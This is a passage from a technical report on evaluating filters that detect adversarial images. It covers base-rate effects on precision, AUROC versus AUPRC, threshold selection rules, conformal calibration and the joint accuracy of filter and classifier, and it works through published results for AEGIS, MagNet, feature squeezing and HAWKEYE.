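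False rejections can also change which of two filters is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, a different task to which the same arithmetic applies. An ensemble, which combines several detectors, had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN. If 1% of images were AI-generated, AIDE-PROGAN's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%. We calculate from these figures that the ensemble caught only about 6% more AI-generated images than AIDE-PROGAN, so at that 1% rate almost all of its extra alarms would be false.

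An operator rarely knows in advance what share of incoming images will be attacks. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied altered images that criminals use for illicit online promotion, and noted that researchers had paid little attention to adversarial images in actual use. The share also depends on the attacker, who may send nothing for months and then thousands of images in an hour. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore recommends that researchers report precision over a plausible range of attack shares and state which shares they assumed.

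### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rarely the thing it tests for occurs. Psychologists and statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. In this report, the base rate is called the attack share. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies base-rate reasoning to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the healthy people is far more than all the sick people.

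Axelsson's example is a small network with a few dozen users and a million log entries a day. He assumes two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, so 20 entries in a million are signs of an attack. Even a program that catches every one of them needs a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, and Axelsson concludes that false alarms are what limits such systems.

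Even with a limit on the number of false alarms, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Axelsson groups the log entries into 100,000 events a day and considers an operator who accepts 100 false alarms a day, a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. With only two break-ins to find, about 2% of the alarms are real.

How people respond to such alarms is the less certain part of the argument. Axelsson found no experiments on operators of intrusion detection systems, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also recalled old advice to burglars to break in during normal operating hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

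Axelsson then compared published results with his requirement. Several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few came close to the target. The systems dated from the 1990s, and Axelsson acknowledged that his attack share was an assumption. An image filter may face a far higher share of attacks than the 20 in a million he assumed. But AEGIS's false rejection rate of 3.8% is 3,800 times the rate he asked for, and at his assumed attack share about 1 in 2,000 of its alarms would be real (our arithmetic).

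Acting on every alarm costs too much, but ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. To address this dilemma, the later paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms instead of a fixed reaction to each one.

### What AUROC leaves out

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not change with the attack share, because neither recall nor the false rejection rate does.

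The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUPRC, rises with the share of attacks among incoming images because precision does. If a filter's score is uninformative, attacks make up the same share of its rejections as of the incoming images, so the AUPRC equals that share. An AUPRC of 60% would be poor if half the images were adversarial but remarkable if one in a thousand were.

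Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated scores for 1,000 positives, which correspond to adversarial images here, and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same in both cases. At one point on one of these curves, the threshold caught 500 positives and produced 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives, but 1,600 with 10,000. Precision therefore fell from about 75% to about 25%, a drop visible only in the precision-recall curve.

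Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation also included two scores with the same AUROC of 80% but very different recall at strict thresholds. We calculated the recall of each exactly from the score distributions they specified. When the filter rejects 1% of negatives, one score catches 32% of positives and the other 4%. If 1% of all cases were positive, the precision would be 24% for the first and 4% for the second.

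A filter can have a high AUROC but catch few attacks at the false rejection rates an operator would accept, because the AUROC averages recall over every false rejection rate from 0% to 100%. Few operators would reject more than a small percentage of clean images, yet half of that range lies above 50%. Recall at false rejection rates below 5% can contribute at most 5 percentage points to the AUROC. A filter that caught no adversarial images until it rejected 5% of clean ones, and caught all of them beyond that point, would have an AUROC of 95% but be useless to an operator who can tolerate rejecting only 3%.

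*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports the same gap in practice. One detector had an AUROC of 87.9%, but when 2% of cases were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them produced 12 false alerts for every true one. Another had an AUROC of 93.6% and a precision of 24%, but it caught only 68% of attacks in the test, not the intended 80%.

### Which curve suits rare attacks

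Many researchers conclude from such examples that the AUPRC is a better measure than the AUROC whenever positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, warns that the AUROC can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other and says the precision-recall curve is often more informative. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUROC because its aim is to control the proportion of detections that are false. A low false positive rate does not guarantee that this proportion is low when negatives vastly outnumber positives.

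Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared the two areas on real data, using five programs that look for a type of gene. One of their test sets had 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 88.6%, had an AUPRC of only 5.4%, while another had an AUROC of 77.2% and an AUPRC of 10.6%. Someone who wanted a short list of promising candidates and chose by AUROC would probably have picked the wrong program.

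McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weigh false positives. To see this, take each adversarial image in turn, place the threshold t at its score, and let F(t) be the false rejection rate at that threshold and A(t) the share of all images that score above it. Then average over the adversarial images:

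AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − average of (1 − π)F(t)/A(t)

The fraction in the second line is the share of rejections that are wrong, so the AUPRC is the average precision. A(t) is small at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives more weight to clean images with very high scores. The AUROC gives equal weight to false rejections at every threshold.

McDermott and colleagues then consider a single mistake, an adversarial image ranked just below a clean one. Swapping the two raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on which mistakes do the most harm, which can't be determined from the rarity of attacks alone. If a missed attack is the greater danger, the operator will set a low threshold, and mistakes near the top of the ranking won't change which attacks get through.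 McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC in that case, and also for comparing models when nobody yet knows how they will be used. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs.

They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, they made small random changes to the ranking and kept those that most improved the AUPRC. This made the ranking worse within the 1% group, whereas selecting by AUROC improved it in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed more. If a filter serves several customers, choosing it by AUPRC could similarly improve protection for the customer who is attacked most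 while neglecting the others.

Many papers that claim the AUPRC is better for rare events lack a source that supports the claim. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mostly concerned with what a reader can learn from a curve about performance in use, and McDermott and colleagues accept that precision-recall curves can be useful for that. They object to using the area under the curve as a general way to rank models. An operator who already has a tolerable false rejection rate in mind doesn't need the area under either the ROC or the precision-recall curve. Recall at that rate, together with precision over a range of attack shares, describes how the filter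 will perform at the threshold the operator will use.

### AEGIS's areas under the curve

Boughdiri and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% and an AUPRC of 90.2% for the whole AEGIS pipeline. The AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of adversarial and clean images used to calculate it. Five-sixths of the full test set is adversarial, so an uninformative score would have an AUPRC of 83.3% on that set. If the ROC curve has no dips, we calculate that an AUROC of 92.1% on the full set implies an AUPRC of at least 96.9%. The published 90.2% is lower, so it probably comes from a different mix. Boughdiri and colleagues may have calculated the AUPRC separately for each attack, against an equal number of clean images, in which case the corresponding minimum is 86.4%.

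The discriminator's own rates lead to a stranger result. Its operating point, a recall of 89.6% at a false rejection rate of 3.8%, is one point on its ROC curve. The curve also starts at 0% for both rates and ends at 100% for both. If it is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, the smallest possible area is the area under the two straight lines through these three points:

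(1 + R − F)/2 = (1 + 0.896 − 0.038)/2 = 92.9%

By our arithmetic, the discriminator alone would therefore have a higher AUROC than the 92.1% reported for all three stages together. If its true recall is 95.2%, as the averaging explanation implies, its minimum AUROC rises to 95.7%.

Axelsson explains why a good detector's ROC curve should never dip below a straight line between two of its points. An operator can reach any point on that line by choosing at random, for each case, between the two corresponding thresholds, so a detector whose curve falls below the line does worse than a random choice between two of its own settings. Real networks can still have such dips. If the only requirement is that the curve never falls as the false rejection rate rises, the minimum AUROC drops to 86.2% and the conflict disappears.

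It is also possible that the full pipeline really does rank images worse than its first stage. In the pseudocode, the final stage receives only the five stability measures and not the discriminator's output, so it could lose information the discriminator had. But Boughdiri and colleagues report that removing the discriminator lowers the pipeline's AUROC from 92.1% to 87.5%, which should not happen if the final stage ignores its output. An AUROC for the discriminator alone would show which explanation is right.

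## Choosing the threshold

The area under a curve summarises a filter over all thresholds, but a filter in use has only one. Its operator must decide how many clean images to reject to catch more attacks. The usual rules are to cap false rejections on a sample of clean images, to maximise accuracy or a similar measure on a labelled mix of clean and adversarial images, to weigh the harm done by each type of error, or to rank each new image against clean ones.

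### How recall falls as the threshold rises

A higher threshold lowers both recall and the false rejection rate, because fewer adversarial and clean images score above it. The loss of recall depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. Boughdiri and colleagues give only one operating point for SemantiGAN, a recall of 89.6% at a false rejection rate of 3.8%, so estimating other operating points requires an assumption.

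Suppose, as an illustration, that the scores of clean images follow a bell curve and those of adversarial images follow a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. A threshold that rejects 3.8% of clean images then lies 1.77 standard deviations above the clean average. For 89.6% of adversarial images to exceed it, their average must lie another 1.26 standard deviations higher, so the two averages are about 3.03 apart. If z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the clean average, then

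F = 1 − Φ(z) and R = Φ(3.03 − z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The table shows what this implies, with the precision when 1% of incoming images are adversarial. All of the figures are our calculations except the published operating point.

| Threshold z | False rejection rate | Recall | Precision at a 1% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 9% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 92% | 16% |
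| 1.77 | 3.8% | 89.6% | 19% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 76% | 43% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 48% | 83% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 25% | 96% |

Each further cut in the false rejection rate reduces recall by more. In a set of 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are adversarial, lowering the rate from 3.8% to 1% saves about 2,770 clean images from rejection and lets through about 136 more attacks, or one for every 20 clean images saved. Lowering it again to 0.1% saves about 890 clean images and lets through about 283 more attacks, or one for every three.

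Real scores rarely form two neat bell curves, and we can infer little about stricter thresholds from the published operating point alone. If we assume only that the ROC curve is concave, SemantiGAN's recall at a false rejection rate of 1% could be anywhere from 24% to 89.6%. At a rate of 0.1%, it could be as low as 2%.

### A quota on clean images

The simplest rule is to cap the share of clean images that the filter may reject. The operator runs the filter on a validation set of clean images not used in training and picks the threshold that rejects the permitted share. This requires no adversarial images and no estimate of how common attacks are, and it works with any score.

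Meng set MagNet's thresholds this way, using 5,000 clean images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each of two detectors could reject at most 0.1% of the images, or five. On CIFAR-10, the quota was 0.5% for the detector that uses reconstruction error and 1% for each of the two that use divergence. Any one detector can reject an image, so the whole filter can reject more clean images than a single quota allows. Meng advises only that the quota should suit the system's requirements.

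The operator needs the lowest threshold that keeps false rejections on the validation set below the quota, because it catches the most attacks. Meng mistakenly describes the rule as choosing the highest such threshold. False rejections fall as the threshold rises, so there is no highest threshold that qualifies, and a very high one would reject nothing. Meng evidently meant the lowest, having written in the same passage that the threshold should be as low as possible without flagging normal images.

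An operator cannot work out recall from the quota alone. If the bell curves above were accurate, a filter with a quota of 0.1% would miss more than half of all attacks, and the operator could not discover this by testing on clean validation images.

The quota also holds only while incoming clean images resemble the validation set. A new camera or darker weather might raise the scores of clean images. If those scores follow a bell curve and their average rose by half a standard deviation, a threshold set to reject 1% of clean images would reject 3.4%, and one set for 0.1% would reject about 0.5%. The stricter quota is exceeded by a larger factor because its threshold lies farther out in the tail of the curve.

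### The best result on a labelled mix

An operator who has examples of attacks can choose the threshold that performs best on a mix of clean and adversarial images. The measure is often accuracy, the share of images that the filter sorts correctly, or F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It gives no credit for clean images that the filter correctly accepts.

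For an early version of feature squeezing, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) chose the threshold that most accurately separated clean images from adversarial ones. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, they took 6,000 clean and 6,000 adversarial images from each of two collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose the threshold using half of the images and tested it on the other half. On MNIST, the threshold was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the filter caught 99.3% of adversarial images while rejecting 1.7% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.74, and the filter caught 95.3% of adversarial images but rejected 20.3% of clean ones.

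Xu and colleagues blame the CIFAR-10 result on a weak classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of clean images correctly. Its predictions for many clean images were unstable, so squeezing changed them too. But the rule of maximising accuracy also played a part. When half of the images are adversarial, wrongly rejecting one more clean image improves accuracy if doing so catches more than one extra attack. If only 1% of images were adversarial, the same filter would sort about 80% of images correctly, while a filter that accepted everything would sort 99% correctly. The later version of feature squeezing instead sets a quota for how many clean images may be rejected.

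The best threshold for a mix therefore depends on what share of it is attacks. The next table applies both measures to the two bell curves. All rows use the same filter and differ only in attack share.

| Attack share in the mix | Most accurate threshold: false rejection rate | Recall | Threshold with the highest F1: false rejection rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5% | 94% | 7.0% | 94% |
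| 10% | 1.3% | 79% | 1.7% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 50% | 0.27% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 22% | 0.04% | 37% |

If an operator tunes the filter on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but only one image in a thousand is adversarial in real traffic, the filter will reject far more clean images than if the operator had tuned it on real traffic using the same measure.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the general condition. Let f_A(s) and f_C(s) be the density of score s among adversarial and clean images, meaning how common that score is in each group. The filter with the highest F1 rejects an image with score s when

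π f_A(s) / ((1 − π) f_C(s)) ≥ J

The threshold that maximizes F1 is the score at which the odds that an image is adversarial equal J. J is the number of attacks caught at that threshold, divided by the number of images that are adversarial, rejected or both. For accuracy, the best threshold is the score at which the odds equal 1. Both thresholds depend on the attack share π, and the one for F1 also depends on how well the filter does on images with other scores.

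The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the other images in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider an image with a 10% probability of being positive, which here means adversarial. If all the other images are less suspicious, maximising F1 means rejecting it. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%, the best threshold is about one third, so the filter should accept the same image. They also show that if the score carries no information, F1 is highest when the filter rejects everything. With an attack share of 1%, rejecting everything gives an F1 of about 2%, while accepting everything gives 0.

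The result is simpler for calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if they match the true frequency of adversarial images, so that 30% of images with a score of 0.30 are adversarial. The threshold that maximizes F1 is then half the maximum F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

AEGIS's threshold of 0.72 does not fit this result. Boughdiri and colleagues call it optimal and say they chose it for the best trade-off between precision and recall, but they don't define the trade-off or report the rates at other thresholds. Their published precision and recall give an F1 of 91.5%, so if they meant to maximise F1, the threshold for a calibrated score would be about 0.46. Maximising accuracy would give 0.50.

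The figure may be higher because SemantiGAN's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as those of neural networks often are. The 0.72 may also apply to the largest of the five attack probabilities and not to their sum, or the trade-off may have given extra weight to precision. A table of precision and recall at several thresholds would help to identify the reason, and would let operators choose a threshold for their own traffic. AEGIS's validation set is half adversarial, so a threshold tuned on it suits traffic in which half the images are attacks.

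### Weighing the costs of the two errors

An operator can also start from the harm that each error does. Let C_F be the cost of rejecting a clean image and C_M the cost of missing an attack. Among images with score s, the average cost of rejecting is proportional to (1 − π) f_C(s) C_F, and the average cost of accepting is proportional to π f_A(s) C_M. Rejecting is cheaper when

f_A(s) / f_C(s) > (1 − π)/π × C_F/C_M

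The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among adversarial images than among clean ones. The right side depends only on the attack share and the weight given to each kind of error. Lipton and colleagues point out that this is the main difference from F1, where the threshold also depends on the filter's performance on the whole batch.

Suppose a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false rejection and 1% of images are adversarial. The right side is then 99 × 1/100, or about 1, so the filter should reject any image whose score is more common among attacks than among clean images. For the two bell curves, this threshold is halfway between their averages. It rejects 6.5% of clean images and catches 94% of attacks. If only 0.1% of images are adversarial, the right side rises to about 10, and the best threshold rejects 1.1% of clean images and catches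 78% of attacks.

Overestimating the attack share tenfold can double the total loss from the filter's errors. Suppose the operator assumes 1% when the true share is 0.1%. If a false rejection counts as one unit of loss, the total is about 7,100 units per 100,000 images, compared with 3,400 at the right threshold. This is still better than having no filter, which would give a loss of 10,000.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the relative harm of the two errors for which an existing threshold is right. If SemantiGAN's score is the total probability of an attack and is calibrated for the equal mix it was trained on, a threshold of 0.72 means rejecting an image when the odds of an attack exceed 72 to 28, or about 2.6 to 1. If half of the incoming images were attacks, this threshold would be right only if a false rejection were 2.6 times as harmful as a missed attack, which would be a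 strange priority for a safety filter. If 1% were attacks, it would be right if a missed attack were about 39 times as harmful as a false rejection, which is more plausible.

Choosing the threshold that minimizes expected loss takes more information than limiting the share of clean images rejected. It requires the share of images that are adversarial, the harm from each type of error, and the distributions of filter scores for clean and adversarial images. The adversarial distribution has to be estimated from example attacks, and an attacker may send images unlike them.

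A single threshold may also be the wrong kind of rule. If clean scores spread more widely than adversarial ones, the highest scores may come mostly from unusual clean images. A better rule would then reject images in a middle band of scores and accept those above it.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a quota on clean images into a guarantee. The operator sets aside n clean images that the filter has not seen in training and records their scores. When a new image arrives with score s, the filter computes

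p = (1 + number of recorded scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and rejects the image if p is at most α, the permitted false rejection rate. With 999 recorded scores and α = 1%, it rejects an image if no more than nine of them are as high. If the new image is clean, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1%. This holds for any score and any distribution, without bell curves. Ties can only make false rejections rarer.

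The conformal rule is slightly stricter than Meng's. With 5,000 clean images and a limit of 0.1%, Meng's rule allows five of them to exceed the threshold, which puts it at the sixth-highest score. A new clean image then has a 6 in 5,001 chance, or 0.12%, of exceeding it. The conformal rule puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which lowers the chance to just under 0.1%. Since p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded scores, a filter with fewer than 999 scores cannot reject anything at a limit of 0.1%.

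The guarantee assumes that the recorded images and the new clean image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the recorded images come from summer and the new ones from winter. It also fails if the operator records scores for images that trained the filter. An autoencoder rebuilds its training images unusually well, so their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low.

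Refreshing the sample from recent traffic can correct for seasonal change, but some of that traffic may be adversarial. Suppose 1% of the refreshed sample consists of unnoticed attacks. With the two bell curves and a limit of 0.1%, attacks make up nearly all of the highest-scoring 0.1% of the sample, so the threshold rises and recall drops from 48% to about 10%.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. If a particular sample happens to contain few high-scoring images, the filter will reject too many clean images for as long as it uses that sample. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) developed a stricter version of p that is valid for the particular sample in use.

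An ordinary confidence bound on the false rejection rate applies only to a threshold that the operator fixed in advance. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results tends to pick one that did well by luck. It is possible to derive a bound that covers every threshold at once, and this bound stays valid after such a search.

Bates and colleagues also prove that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are wrong. A low false discovery rate means high precision, so an operator can set a target for precision without knowing the attack share. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works on a batch of m images. Given a permitted false discovery rate q, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and rejects the first k images.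 If it rejects 100 images out of 10,000 with q = 10%, each has a p-value of at most 0.1%. The cutoff adapts to the batch, and when attacks are rare the procedure rejects few images or none. But it needs the whole batch first, so it can't be used where each image needs an immediate answer.

No version of the method guarantees any level of recall, because the p-values compare an image only with clean ones. An adversarial image that scores like a clean one passes the filter.

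### How many clean images a low quota needs

When the allowed false rejection rate is low, the threshold depends on a handful of clean images. If the true false rejection rate is F, the chance that a filter rejects none of n clean images is (1 − F)ⁿ. For F = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 clean images with no false rejections to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1%. With one false rejection, the operator needs about 4,700 images, and with five, about 10,500. Claiming a rate under 0.01% takes ten times as many images in each case.

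By this standard, MagNet's 5,000 validation images were too few for a quota of 0.1%. If five of them exceeded a detector's threshold, our calculation gives a 62% chance that the detector's true false rejection rate was above 0.1%, and a plausible range from 0.04% to 0.23%. To be 95% confident that the rate was within the quota, Meng could have let only one of the 5,000 images exceed the threshold, which would have lowered recall somewhat. Higher quotas are easier to verify. For the detectors with a quota of 1% on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.8% to 1.3%. AEGIS's 3.8% comes from 10,000 clean test images, so allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is between about 3.4% and 4.2%.

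These figures assume that the images are independent. Three thousand frames from one video would support a much weaker claim, because they are near-copies of a few scenes.

### Strong and weak attacks

A threshold that catches strong attacks can miss weak ones. Slightly altered images usually get lower scores, so more of them stay below the threshold, while the false rejection rate stays the same.

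Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, tested feature squeezing on MNIST. They chose a threshold that rejected 3.8% of clean images and caught 91% of adversarial images when the attack shifted pixel values by up to 32 of 256 levels. The same threshold caught only 58% when the shifts were at most two levels. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of these weaker attacks raised the false rejection rate to 17.9%. A detection rate therefore means little without the strength of the attack, and Koo and colleagues complain that earlier results for feature squeezing left it implicit.

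HAWKEYE, the rival filter that Koo and colleagues presented, has a similar weakness. Like feature squeezing, it compares the classifier's outputs before and after rounding the pixel values, but it passes the whole list of differences to a small network, which gives a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it also rejected 3.8% of clean MNIST images. It caught every FGSM image with shifts of 16 or 32 levels and 98% of those with shifts of eight, but only 63% at four levels and 17% at two.

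Koo and colleagues reply that weak alterations seldom fool the digit classifier, so it still labels most of the images that HAWKEYE misses correctly. They propose counting only the altered images that both pass the filter and get a wrong label. This is a reasonable way to compare thresholds, but missed images are more likely to be mislabeled on ImageNet, where even shifts of two levels fooled the classifier more than 85% of the time without a filter.

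Koo and colleagues also tried to reduce false rejections without raising the threshold. They trained two versions of HAWKEYE with different amounts of rounding and rejected an image only if both versions flagged it. If the two versions made mistakes independently, the combined false rejection rate would be the product of their separate rates. On MNIST, rates of 3.8% and 5.1% would give 0.19%, and they measured 0.2%. On ImageNet, rates of about 18% and 19% would give 3.5%, but they measured 8.8%, so the two versions often flagged the same clean images. The pair also caught fewer weak attacks. With shifts of two levels, about 40% of altered ImageNet images got past the pair and fooled the classifier.

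An operator who expects attacks of many strengths could set the threshold using the weakest attack that still does damage. Stronger attacks of the same type should then score higher and be easier to catch. However, in the HAWKEYE results, a threshold set this way rejected almost one clean digit in five under feature squeezing.

### A separate threshold for each class

Clean images of some classes may score higher than those of others. If so, a single threshold rejects too many clean images of one class and can miss adversarial images in another. An alternative is to give each class its own threshold.

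Smutny (2025) tried this on MNIST for the related task of finding mislabelled or altered images in a training set before training a classifier on them. He trained one GAN discriminator for each digit, using 1,000 images of that digit. Each discriminator outputs a confidence score for whether an image is a normal example of its digit, and the filter flags images that score below the threshold.

Each digit's threshold was the average confidence for a separate sample of clean images of that digit. At these thresholds, the discriminators caught all altered images once the alteration reached a size of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. With a threshold of 0 for every digit, they caught few, if any, until the size reached 0.1.

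The rule produced a steady stream of false alarms at every attack strength, because in a roughly symmetric distribution about half of the values lie below the average. Smutny accepts the false alarms because a person can review or discard the flagged images, and he considers a poisoned training image much worse. But a filter in front of a working classifier could hardly reject half of the clean images. For future work, Smutny suggests using the ROC curve for the smallest alteration that matters to find a threshold that catches every image altered that much.

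Changing the threshold cannot help when a discriminator scores the wrong images higher. The discriminator for the digit 4 gave higher confidence to images of 1 and 9 than to real 4s, so any threshold that accepted most 4s would also accept 1s and 9s. For most other digits, the scores separated at least partly.

A further problem with this approach is that an incoming image's true class is unknown at classification time. The filter has only the classifier's label, which is wrong when an attack succeeds. If an attacker alters a 9 so that the classifier labels it 4, the filter would apply the discriminator for 4, which might well accept the image. An attacker who can choose the false label could target the class with the most lenient check.

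Setting a separate threshold for each class also leaves fewer clean images for each threshold. Tiny ImageNet has 50 validation photographs for each of its 200 classes. If none of the 50 photographs in a class exceeds the threshold, the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the false rejection rate for that class is below about 6%. With 50 photographs, the conformal rule cannot enforce a limit below 1 in 51, or about 2%. To claim a rate under 0.1% for each class, an operator would need about 3,000 clean photographs per class without a false alarm. That is 600,000 in total, six times the size of the training set.

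## What the filter does to the accuracy of the whole system

A filter with good recall can still make the whole system less accurate, because it rejects some clean images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and some of the adversarial images it catches would not have fooled the classifier. An operator has to evaluate the filter and classifier together to find out whether the filter helps.

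### Joint accuracy

Meng's rule for a correct decision covers the filter and the classifier together: a clean image must be accepted and labelled correctly, and an adversarial image must be either rejected or labelled correctly. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, apply it to a filter that looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers, and write it as three quantities:

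clean accuracy of the system = P(accepted and labelled correctly)

adversarial accuracy of the system = P(rejected or labelled correctly)

overall accuracy = (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × adversarial accuracy

Adding a filter can only lower clean accuracy and raise adversarial accuracy. A filter that rejects everything has an adversarial accuracy of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0%, so neither figure is very useful without the other.

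How much clean accuracy the system loses depends on which clean images the filter rejects, as well as how many. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly and the filter rejects 4% of them. If the filter picks that 4% at random, 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of clean images are still accepted and labelled correctly. If it rejects only images that the classifier would have mislabelled, the figure stays at 90%. In general, with classifier accuracy a and false rejection rate F, the system's clean accuracy lies between a − F and the smaller of a and 1 − F.

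Many papers report a and F separately, which isn't enough to determine the joint figure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network to check the classifier's label and reject an image when that network gives the label too low a probability. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is 93.0% accurate and the filter rejects 5.6% of clean images, so joint clean accuracy could be anywhere from 87.4% to 93.0%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the classifier mislabels only 3.3% of clean images but the filter rejects 5.1%, so at least 1.9% of clean images must be rejected even though the classifier labels them correctly (our calculations).

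Such a filter rejects images on which two networks disagree. The second network is weaker than the classifier, with an accuracy of 85.7% on CIFAR-10, so it must disagree with many of the classifier's correct labels. Counting the rejected clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly would show whether the filter rejects mostly the classifier's errors.

Adversarial accuracy has a similar range. If the filter's recall is R and the classifier alone labels a share b of adversarial images correctly, the system's adversarial accuracy is at least the larger of R and b, and at most R + b or 100%, whichever is smaller. With R at 90% and b at 50%, adversarial accuracy is 90% if the classifier mislabels every adversarial image the filter misses, and 100% if the classifier labels them all correctly. Against an attack that always fools the classifier, b is 0 and adversarial accuracy equals recall.

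Some papers build the joint rule into precision and recall, which changes what those terms mean. *KoALA* (2025) counts an adversarial image as a true positive if the filter rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly, and a clean image as a false positive if the filter rejects it or the classifier mislabels it. Take the earlier example of 100 images, in which the filter rejected 18 of 20 adversarial images and 4 of 80 clean ones. Suppose the classifier also mislabels 8 of the 76 accepted clean images and correctly labels one of the two missed attacks. By KoALA's definitions, recall rises from 90% to 95% and precision falls from 82% to 61%, although the filter's decisions haven't changed. Eight of KoALA's twelve false positives are images the filter accepted, so its precision doesn't measure what share of the filter's alarms are real.

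### When MagNet's gains outweigh its losses

Meng reported how MagNet changed accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, adding MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. It raised adversarial accuracy from 0% to 93.7% against one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Rejection causes only part of these changes. MagNet also rebuilds each accepted image with an autoencoder, which Meng calls the reformer, and the classifier labels the rebuilt copy. Rebuilding can remove a faint alteration, but it can also damage a clean image. The quotas for MagNet's three CIFAR-10 detectors add up to 2.5% of clean images. If the test images resembled the validation images, rejections account for at most 2.5 of the 3.8 points lost, and the reformer accounts for at least 1.3.

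The reformer also accounts for part of the gain. Meng tested attacks that made the classifier more or less confident in the wrong label. The reformer recovered the right label for many low-confidence attacks, while the detectors caught the high-confidence ones, which usually involve larger changes to the image. Accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where neither part worked at its best, but stayed above 80%.

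Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the attack share. Let L be the loss in clean accuracy and G the gain in adversarial accuracy. Overall accuracy rises if πG is greater than (1 − π)L, which means

π > L / (L + G)

For MagNet, this is 3.8 / (3.8 + 93.7), or about 3.9%. We calculated the overall accuracy in the table by assuming that every attack is of this kind.

| Attack share | Without MagNet | With MagNet |
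|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| 1% | 89.7% | 86.9% |
| 3.9% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 90.3% |

Most operators would consider a successful attack worse than an error on a clean image. If it is k times as bad, the break-even share of attacks becomes L / (L + kG). With k = 100, that share falls to about 0.04%, or one image in 2,500. If 0.1% of images are attacks, the errors on 100,000 images without MagNet would be as bad as about 19,400 errors on clean images, compared with 13,800 with MagNet. Unless attacks are common, whether MagNet is worth using therefore depends mostly on how much worse a successful attack is.

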